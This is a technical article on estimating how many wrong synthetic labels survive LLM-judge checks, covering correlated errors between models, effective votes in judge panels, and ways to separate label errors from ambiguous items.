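Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, examined this problem in searches for legal documents, where a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain no relevant ones and falsely suggest perfect recall. Webber's recommended method starts each group with half an imaginary hit and half an imaginary miss, adds the real counts, and simulates many totals that fit the result. The interval covers the middle 95% of those totals.

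Applied to this audit, the method gives roughly 160 to 480 missed errors. Recall could therefore be about 66% to 85%, and the original error rate about 8.7% to 11.2%. Halving the width of these intervals would take about four times as many audited labels. Subdividing the mixed group would also help, since that group combines products with one dissenting judge and products that split the panel almost evenly.

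Mistakes by the auditor add uncertainty that these intervals don't include. The first annotator could see the panel's label, which might have encouraged agreement with it. A second annotator, who couldn't see it, overturned only five labels, so there is no sign that the first was too lenient. If those five were all in the mixed group and the second annotator was right, only about 112 errors went undisputed, and recall was 89%. The paper also reports that the two annotators disagreed on five items. This can't be right if they reviewed the same sample, because the first overturned 12 labels and the second overturned five, so they must have disagreed on at least seven.

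Undisputed labels can be much worse than these. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) audited stretches of audio where a transcript and a model agreed on who was speaking. The agreed label was wrong 3.5% of the time for "teacher" and 56.5% of the time for "student", mostly because the "student" label also covered noise and silence. An audit should therefore sample each label separately. In *SynthAVE*, the expert overturned 5.0% of the UNKNOWN labels in the sample, 2.2% of the CORRECT ones and none of the INCORRECT ones.

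A small audit is also weak evidence that a group has no errors. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar check of a cybersecurity benchmark. Reviewers examined 90 of 1,400 tasks that had received the same label in two rounds of model labelling. They found two errors, and the paper warns that groups in which they found none may still contain some.

### The reported 98% precision and 95% recall

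*SynthAVE* also reports a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 95.2% for what it calls "bad label detection". Both are far above the 66.8% and 78% calculated here. The paper doesn't define either measure, but its table of the panel's mistakes suggests how they were calculated.

According to the final labels, 2,008 products had a value that the text contradicted. The panel called 1,747 of these INCORRECT, 88 CORRECT and 173 UNKNOWN. It also called 35 values INCORRECT that the final labels marked CORRECT. Leaving out every case that involves UNKNOWN gives a precision of 1,747/(1,747 + 35), or 98.0%, and a recall of 1,747/(1,747 + 88), or 95.2%. These match the published figures.

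If this reconstruction is right, the figures measure how well the panel tells contradicted values from supported ones when UNKNOWN, the hardest label, is excluded, not how well it finds wrong synthetic labels. If the generator rightly labelled a product INCORRECT and the panel agrees, that counts as a success, although there was no label error to find. The figures also depend heavily on excluding UNKNOWN. Including it lowers precision for INCORRECT values to 91.5% and recall to 87.0%.

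### Why 95% agreement is partly built in

The main reported result is that the panel agreed with human experts 95.2% of the time, though the 630 mistakes imply 95.0%. This figure counts all 11,310 undisputed labels, 88.9% of the dataset, as agreement because the protocol accepted them as correct. The expert saw only an audited sample of them. Reported agreement would therefore have been 88.9% even if the expert had rejected the panel's label in every dispute. In the disputes the expert reviewed, the panel was right 55.5% of the time.

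Medical researchers know this design as discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect one and give a further test only to the patients whose results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) notes that experts generally advise against this design because it gives biased estimates. Modified versions also retest some of the patients whose results agree, just as the *SynthAVE* audit included some cases of agreement, but the review calls for more research into whether this removes the bias.

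As a rough correction based on the audit, counting 268 undisputed errors would put the panel's accuracy at 92.9% and the generator's at 90.5%. The panel's lead stays at about 2.5 percentage points because an undisputed error counts equally against both.

### Larger majorities and smaller panels

The panel's label matched the final one much more often when more judges supported it.

| Judges supporting the panel's label | Products | Matched the final label |
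|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 172 | 65.1% |
| 11–14 | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 15–17 | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| 18–21 | 9,958 | 98.8% |
| All 21 (included in the row above) | 4,612 | 100.0% |

These percentages are too high for the same reason as the overall agreement. They also imply about 550 mistakes by the panel rather than 630, a difference too large to be rounding. The trend is still clear enough to use. Under the protocol, a synthetic label passed without review whether nine judges supported it or 21 did. Also sending the expert the labels that won narrowly would probably catch some of the missed errors and add little work, because only 1,370 products had 14 or fewer judges behind the winning label, and the expert had already seen some of those.

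Adding models helped more than adding prompts. A single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average, and the best judge was right 92.1% of the time. Three judges from one model with different prompts averaged 89.9%, while three different models with the same prompt averaged 91.8%. Nine judges, from three models with three prompts each, averaged 93.7%. The researchers estimate the full panel had only about 2.6 effective votes.

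However, the comparison favours the full panel, because the final label on every undisputed product is by definition the full panel's label. A smaller panel that corrects an error in one of those labels is marked wrong. The real benefit of going from nine judges to 21 may therefore be smaller than it looks.

### What the check cost

Running all 21 judges cost $290.50, or $22.83 per 1,000 products. One model accounted for almost half of this, and leaving it out would have reduced the cost to $11.57 per 1,000. A panel of nine judges from three cheaper models would have cost $2.08 per 1,000.

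Those figures don't include the time of the expert, who reviewed 1,416 disputes. *SynthAVE* puts ordinary human labelling at 10 to 50 cents per label. At those rates, the disputes would add $142 to $708 and the 400 audited labels another $40 to $200, bringing the total to about $470 to $1,200. One human label on every product would cost $1,270 to $6,360. Domain experts probably charge more, so their time would be an even larger part of the cost.

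The expert found one wrong label for every 1.5 disputes reviewed. In the mixed, undisputed group, only about one label in 25 is wrong, so correcting the roughly 268 errors there would mean reviewing nearly 6,700 products. The researchers left those errors in, and advise users of the benchmark to treat differences of a couple of percentage points between systems as inconclusive.

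## Why judges miss wrong labels: shared errors

The judges in *SynthAVE* were right 88% of the time on average. If 21 such judges made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong on fewer than one product in 100,000. The real panel was wrong on at least 5% of the products, because its judges tended to make mistakes on the same ones. A judge can also make the same mistake as the generator, and the check then misses the wrong label because the two agree.

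### How correlation lowers recall

Take a task with only two labels, such as true and false. If the generator and the judge are both wrong about an item, they must have given it the same label, so every joint mistake is a false agreement. Let *p*₁ be the generator's error rate, *p*₂ the judge's error rate, and *r* the correlation between their errors. The correlation is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same items. The rate of false agreement, *FA*, is then given by a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study pairs of models:

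*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance of the errors, which equals their correlation times the two standard deviations. (A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)).)

The check flags an item when exactly one of the two is wrong. It therefore flags a share *p*₁ − *FA* of all items because the label is wrong, and a share *p*₂ − *FA* because the judge is wrong. This gives:

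- recall of flags = 1 − *FA*/*p*₁
- precision of flags = (*p*₁ − *FA*)/(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*FA*)

Suppose the generator is wrong on 10% of items and the judge on 8%. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 items, 100 of which have wrong labels.

| Correlation *r* | Wrong labels missed | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 92 | 72 | 92% | 56% |
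| 0.20 | 24 | 76 | 56 | 76% | 58% |
| 0.36 | 37 | 63 | 43 | 63% | 59% |
| 0.60 | 57 | 43 | 23 | 43% | 65% |

As the generator and judge share more mistakes, precision rises slightly while recall falls sharply. Each shared mistake removes one correct flag and one false alarm, and false alarms fall by a larger proportion here because the judge makes fewer mistakes than the generator. A developer who looks only at flagged items would see fewer disagreements and a slightly higher share of correct flags, and might conclude that the labels were good. If the generator and judge have the same error rate *p*, precision is 50% whatever the correlation *r*, and recall simplifies to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

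A correlation of 0.36 is realistic. *SynthAVE* reports this average between pairs of its judges, and the audit implies about the same figure between the generator and the panel. By the audit's estimates, the generator was wrong on 9.5% of the products, the panel on 7.1%, and both on 3.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 0.7%.

### Wrong answers that coincide

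When a task has more than two labels, the generator and the judges can both be wrong and still disagree, which flags the example. In *SynthAVE*, the generator and the panel were both wrong on about 428 products but gave different labels on 160 of them. If their wrong labels had always matched, the panel's recall would have been about 65% instead of 78%. Recall therefore also depends on how often the generator and the judges choose the same wrong label when both are wrong.

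*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

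In the example above with a correlation of 0.36, the generator and judge are both wrong on 37 items. If 60% of their wrong answers match, 22 of those items are false agreements and recall is 78%. If a third match, recall is 88%. More answer options therefore help a label check, but less than they would if models chose wrong answers at random.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. In a regression on the HELM data, having the same developer added about two percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than five points. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer or base architecture mattered more than accuracy.

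Shared errors also distort estimates of how many labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. With two possible labels, the disagreement rate is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*FA*, which is lower than the generator's true error rate whenever the generator shares more than half of the judge's mistakes. This may well happen when a weak generator is paired with a strong judge, because the generator makes many mistakes and the judge makes few.

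Some of these "wrong" answers were in fact right. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same supposedly wrong option, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Faulty keys therefore inflate measured error correlations somewhat. They are also the errors that a label check is meant to find, and here near-unanimous disagreement with the key was an excellent signal of them. Bradley adds that such cases are exceptional and that most questions have a single correct answer, which the key gives.

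### Similar mistakes in stronger models

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by the largest value it could have.

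Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement would be 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to the options, so it can distinguish a confident match from a chance one.

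Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without a reference answer, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the study adjusted for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. In a pipeline where a judge verifies the generator's answers, the judge is likely to approve a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake. The study is observational, so part of the effect could come from a shared style, as in the preference-leakage experiments.

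They then grouped 130 models by accuracy on two benchmarks and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for current models or free-text answers.

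Even if the trend continues, better models can produce cleaner datasets. Suppose an older generator and judge each have an error rate of 20%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. In 1,000 items, 200 labels are wrong and the check misses 88 of them, for a recall of 56%. If a stronger pair has error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, 50 labels are wrong and the check misses 26 of them. Recall falls to about 48%, but far fewer wrong labels remain in the dataset.

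### What extra judges add

The correlation between a judge's errors and the generator's determines how many wrong labels the judge misses, and the correlation between the judges' errors determines how much a second judge would add. Suppose a judge misses 37 wrong labels, 25 because of a misconception that every available model shares and 12 because of its own lapses. More judges could catch most of the 12 but none of the 25. Nine copies of a judge whose errors are independent of the generator's would catch no more than one copy does, but in the example above one copy already catches 92%.

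Effective votes measure the redundancy within a panel. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of a single judge. The average of *n* independent judges would have a variance of 1/*n* times that of one judge. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated. For any positive correlation *r*, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, however large the panel. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* had about 2.6 effective votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would have only about 2.8.

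*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 natural language inference examples from MNLI, for each of which earlier researchers had collected 100 human labels. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Panels of five had 1.96 on average, so going from five judges to nine added only 0.22.

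Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the sampling temperature left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and their shared label was wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items. All nine were wrong on 51 items in total. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

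The 90.9% figure is lower than it would be on a typical dataset, because Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. In *SynthAVE*, by comparison, the expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels in the audit. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the high-disagreement third, and on average 35% of the human annotators chose the same label as the panel. Some of these items are probably ambiguous, but ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

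Kohli repeated the test on two more inference datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The table's last column shows how accurate the majority would be if the judges made each kind of mistake at the same rate, but independently of one another.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
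| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli's panel barely beat its best judge on one dataset and lost to it on the other three. In *SynthAVE*, the panel scored 95.0% and the best judge 92.1%, even though the judges were about as correlated as Kohli's. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Kohli used human labels, while the scoring in *SynthAVE* favours the panel. Correcting for undisputed errors lowers the panel's accuracy to 92.9%. The best judge would overtake the panel if it had the right label on about 70% of the products with those errors, which seems unlikely because most of the panel got them wrong. So the panel's lead is probably real but smaller than reported.

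A developer also can't tell which judge is best without some correct labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. A panel is a reasonable hedge if no adjudicated sample exists, but with such a sample, picking one good judge may work better and will cost less.

### Weighting judges without correct answers

A developer might want to give more weight to better judges. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates the weights from the judges' labels alone. It starts with a provisional label for each item, usually the majority vote. It then estimates how often each judge gives each label for items with a given provisional label. It uses these rates to calculate the probability of each label for each item, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

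The method assumes that judges make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label. Suppose judges A and B always give the same label and are right 85% of the time, while judge C is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them. On a task with two labels, the majority vote always matches A and B, so their estimated error rate is zero. C matches the resulting provisional labels only 78% of the time and therefore appears to be the least accurate judge, although it is the most accurate. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the new labels are again those of A and B.

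The same thing can happen if a developer includes the generator as one of the voters. When the generator and a judge share errors, the method counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

Weighting judges can't recover information that none of them provides, and it helped little in Kohli's tests. Compared with a plain majority vote, Dawid–Skene was less accurate on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%), 0.8 points more accurate on AlphaNLI, and almost the same on the other two datasets. Weighting judges by their accuracy against the human labels, which requires correct answers for some items, gained only 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere.

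Gorbett and colleagues used the method instead to estimate, without labels, an upper limit on false agreement between two models. False agreement can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate model, so they set the limit at the lower of Dawid–Skene's two estimated error rates. For models' text answers, measured false agreement exceeded this estimated limit in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset. On film reviews, it exceeded the limit for 51 of 78 pairs.

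### When every model is wrong

A vote among judges, or any other rule that selects one of their answers, cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026) uses this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to show that if all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, such a rule can be right on at most 1 − β of them.

Chen measured β with 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems from MATH-500, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Because all the models failed on only 17 problems, the 95% interval for β is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

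The correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10 items out of 100, and each pair shares three of those mistakes. The whole panel is wrong on three items if all the pairs share the same three mistakes, but on none if each pair shares a different three. The error rates and pairwise correlations are identical in both cases. Real models appear to be closer to the first case. When Chen fitted a standard statistical model to all the pairwise correlations on MATH-500, it predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

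The ceiling limits a label check's ability to correct labels more than its ability to detect wrong ones. If all the judges are wrong but give different answers, at least one differs from the generator and can flag the label, even though none has the right answer. A wrong label escapes every flagging rule only if all the judges repeat it. Ding found that models from different developers can give the same wrong answer even on hard questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 hard questions that both missed.

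The format of the questions also affects how often every model fails. Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with four options and then without any. For every multiple-choice question, at least one model was right, but all of them failed on ten of the free-response versions. (A panel of five models graded the free-response answers.) Among dozens of models, some will pick the right letter by luck, so a multiple-choice test can hide questions that none of them can solve. In a label check, lucky guesses will catch some wrong labels, but a judge that guesses will also flag many right ones.

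### Judges from other families

Choosing a judge from a different model family is the usual way to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach on 15 open-weight models from five families, which had to accept or reject claims from five datasets. They mostly measured the models' verdicts with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. In this study, false agreement is the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

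With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families, while false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42 within them), but false agreement was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Both differences in false agreement are much smaller than the variation between individual pairs of models, which ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

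The gain is so small because, by the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement in these data. The rest is the overlap that two models with those error rates would have by chance. Reducing the correlation by 0.1 therefore lowers false agreement by only about one percentage point, and a less accurate judge can easily cancel that reduction.

A difference of one point can still matter when few labels are wrong. In the earlier example, switching to an equally accurate judge that lowers the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the missed wrong labels from 37 to 29 and raise recall from 63% to 71%. If the new judge has an error rate of 12% instead of 8%, the check again misses 37 wrong labels, and it flags 83 right ones, up from 43 with the old judge.

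Accuracy had a larger effect than error correlation in the experiment too. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of the models' text answers, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the reduction came from lower error rates, as the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. However, the probes had been trained on labelled claims, and the models that gave the text answers had not.

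Kohli's results also suggest that model family is a poor guide to which judges are independent. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, was at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. This was because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

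It is better to measure shared errors directly by counting how many of the wrong labels in a random adjudicated sample each candidate judge repeats. This count reflects both the judge's accuracy and its correlation with the generator. A small sample may contain too few wrong labels to distinguish between two similar candidates, but it should reveal a judge that repeats most of the generator's mistakes.

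### A lower bound that needs no labels

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even without adjudicated labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, the pair might be "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and we can detect this without knowing which claim is false.

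The share of pairs on which both models accept both claims is the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower than this share. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%.

In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. If both models flip, their answers are consistent and they agree with each other, so their verdicts look the same as those of two models that are right. A stable misconception typically produces this pattern. For example, two models that have both learned the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will accept the claim that it is visible and reject the claim that it isn't.

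The proportion of shared error that the floor reveals varies widely between models. When models answered in text at their normal thresholds, they accepted both claims so often that the floor covered 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from a bias towards "yes". After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to remove the bias, the range was 30–78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it was 5–77%. A low floor is therefore not evidence that two models share few errors, and the floor is least informative for judges that rarely contradict themselves.

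Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the verdicts alone. Without further assumptions, the true rate of false agreement could be anywhere from the floor to the rate at which both models accept a common claim. That upper limit is usually too high to be useful, because it counts every agreement as a possible shared error.

To use the method on synthetic labels, a developer would have the generator and the judge separately assess two claims about each item, such as "this review is positive about the workload" and "this review is not positive about the workload". The second claim could not be "this review is negative about the workload", because both claims would be false for a neutral review. An ambiguous item can also break the guarantee, since the labelling rules may leave both claims defensible. The experiments used claims from existing datasets, but models may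 share more errors when one judges text that the other wrote.

The floor gives a rate but doesn't identify which labels contain the remaining shared errors. To locate these errors, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both models accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the 10% with the lowest confidence, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all the claims that both models accepted. Reviewers with time to check some unflagged labels could start with those where the generator's or judge's confidence was lowest, though errors that both models make with high confidence would still be near the bottom of the list.

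## Telling a wrong label from an ambiguous item

A flagged item may have a wrong label or may be ambiguous, and changing the label of an ambiguous item only replaces one acceptable answer with another. Human annotators face the same problem, and most of the evidence on how to separate the two cases comes from human annotation of natural language inference, where the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral.

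### Disagreement that more labels don't settle

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 crowdworkers label each of nearly 500 inference examples. Often, no label gained a clear lead as more votes were collected, though one should have if the workers had disagreed only through carelessness. The disagreements were too systematic to dismiss as noise.

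Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for every example in ChaosNLI, a dataset they introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). For two of its three parts, they picked examples on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. People still disagreed on most of the examples after 100 labels. (Kohli's panel of nine judges labelled examples of this kind.) Because the selection favoured disputed examples, ChaosNLI can't be used to estimate how common ambiguity is in an ordinary dataset.

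Researchers use the term *human label variation* for cases where people choose different labels for valid reasons. But you can't tell from vote counts alone whether the reasons are valid. If 60 people choose one label and 40 choose another, the item may have two valid readings, or the 40 may have made the same mistake.

### Asking annotators to defend their labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked four annotators to label the same 500 examples from ChaosNLI and explain their choices. Annotators could choose more than one label per example, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each example, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error only if everyone who chose it later rejected their own explanation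 for it.

In one item, the premise is that low marginal costs might bring the price of newspaper preprints down to 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, one chose contradiction, and two chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. In the second round, all four rejected the explanation for entailment, including the annotator who wrote it. The annotator who chose contradiction had argued that the price is in cents, not $5, but rejected that argument on rereading. Both labels are therefore errors, which leaves neutral as the only valid label.

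However, two of the other annotators accepted the argument for contradiction, so a majority vote that excluded the argument's author would have kept contradiction as a second defensible label.

The first round produced 878 different labels, or 1.76 per example, and 129 of them (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 examples. That figure probably counts every example with at least one rejected explanation, because 129 wrong labels can't account for errors in 188 examples. Counting only wrong labels, at most 129 examples (26%) contained an error. After the errors were removed, the examples still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the variation was legitimate.

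Weber-Genzel and colleagues then had several methods rank the 878 labels from most to least suspect.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.15 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's score for the explanations | 0.18 | 21 |
| Low average probability during training | 0.23 | 24 |
| GPT-4's score for the explanations | 0.31 | 46 |
| Few of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 0.33 | 35 |
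| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 0.41 | 42 |
| Few approvals from the other annotators | 0.47 | 47 |

The method that follows a small model during training was only slightly better than chance here on its own, although the closely related averaged margin did very well at finding wrong image labels. Using the method to break ties in the four annotators' counts raised average precision to 0.50, the best result of all.

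GPT-4 had the advantage of reading the annotators' explanations. Of the 54 false alarms in its top 100, at least 43 were on examples with more than one defensible label. It was fairly good at finding disputed examples but much worse at deciding which of their labels were wrong.

### Limits of letting the author decide

This test depends on annotators judging their own work well. Annotators may reject their own clumsy explanation for a correct label, or keep defending a mistake. For "neutral", 153 explanations were rejected by either the annotator who wrote them or a majority of the others, and the annotators who wrote them had accepted 92 of these. The procedure also doesn't cover labels that no annotator chose.

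In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same annotations under two definitions of an error. The first assumes that each example has one true label for everyone, so an annotator makes an error when their label differs from the consensus. The second assumes that annotators can legitimately read an example differently, so an annotator makes an error only if they later reject their own label and explanation.

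Ambiguity had opposite effects under the two definitions of error. On ambiguous examples, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, while the odds of rejecting one's own label were about a third lower. For a typical annotator in Chew and colleagues' model, departures from the consensus rise from roughly 6% to 35%, and self-rejections fall from about 8% to 6%. The first effect is partly a result of the method, because they used the annotations themselves to decide which examples were ambiguous. The second effect is more informative, since people who disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous example usually stood by their reasoning when they saw it again. A consensus rule would therefore count many defensible labels as errors.

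But whether annotators rejected their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the example. An annotator whose tendency to do so was one standard deviation above average had more than three times the average odds of rejecting their own label. Some of the 129 errors may therefore come from unusually strict annotators, while more lenient annotators' mistakes may have gone uncounted. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only four annotators.

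Some pairs of annotators were also more likely to accept each other's labels, even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each person was. These pairs may have shared a valid way of reading the examples, or a bad habit such as judging by how many words the two sentences have in common. Chew and colleagues point out that the statistics can't distinguish these explanations.

Neither definition fully suits synthetic data. Judges can agree in rejecting a defensible label, and the generator that wrote a wrong label can readily approve it by repeating the same error. The useful part of the method is that it requires a reason that somebody can check against the labelling rules.

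### When models argue for every label

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the human annotators with four open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same 500 examples, they asked each model to explain why each of the three labels could be right. The prompt allowed the model to decline to explain any label it couldn't reasonably justify.

The models could decline to explain a label, but three of them explained essentially every label on every example. The fourth explained an average of 2.87 labels per example, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. A model's plausible-sounding case for a second label is therefore almost no evidence that an item is ambiguous.

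In a second step, each model scored its own explanations between 0 and 1. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average score of 0.85 when it was shown one explanation at a time, but 0.65 when it was shown all its explanations for the example together. The other models also gave lower scores when shown their explanations together. Even after Zuo and colleagues discarded the low-scoring explanations, Llama-3.3-70B still had 2.38 labels per example, far more than the 1.5 that remained after human validation.

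These scores did poorly at identifying the errors that human annotators had admitted. The best setting, in which Llama-3.3-70B scored all four models' explanations side by side, had an average precision of 0.27. The two smallest models did about as well as a random ranking. Current models are much stronger and may be better critics, but the tendency to argue for anything needs testing before a pipeline relies on a model's explanations.

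Zuo and colleagues also removed the labels that the models had rejected, fine-tuned two small language models on the rest, and compared their predictions with the 100 crowdworker labels on other ChaosNLI examples. The F1 score improved in all 24 comparisons, but the predicted shares of each label moved further from the crowd's in 23 of them. Removing instead the labels that the human annotators had admitted were errors made both measures worse.

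They conclude that model validation can improve a dataset more than human validation does. But the crowd's answers are an imperfect test of that claim because they include the crowd's mistakes. If 20 of 100 workers misread an example, a model trained on cleaner labels will match the crowd's answers less well.

### What the pattern of votes suggests

Labels alone can still show how the judges disagree. The judges may all disagree with the synthetic label, they may split among themselves, or a single judge may change its answer between attempts.

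Suppose a dataset has 870 clear items with right labels, 30 clear items with wrong labels, and 100 ambiguous items that each allow two labels. Three independent judges each disagree with 5% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones. On an ambiguous item, the generator and each judge choose the more popular of the two labels 70% of the time.

| Judges who differ from the synthetic label | Wrong labels | Ambiguous items | Right labels on clear items |
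|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| One or two | 8 | 63 | 124 |
| None | 0 | 25 | 746 |

In this example, disagreement with the generator by all three judges is a good sign of a wrong label, while a split among the judges usually means that the item is ambiguous or a judge made a mistake. But judges can share preferences as well as mistakes. If all three always chose the more popular label on ambiguous items, they would all disagree with the generator on 30 of those items, more than the 22 wrong labels in the top row.

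An unstable judge is harder to interpret because the item may have two defensible labels, the question may be beyond the judge's ability, or, as Ding found, the order of the options may affect its answer. A stable judge doesn't prove that the item is clear, because a model can resolve the same ambiguity the same way every time.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, provide data on the first two patterns. They gave 3,076 medical questions from four established benchmarks to twelve models from six providers. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the answer keys of three groups of questions:

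- 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with one another
- 107 questions on which all twelve models missed the key
- 60 questions drawn at random from those that all twelve answered correctly

The auditor saw the question, the options and the key, but not the group or any of the twelve models' answers. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second model-based review, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined all 136 objections and upheld 125.

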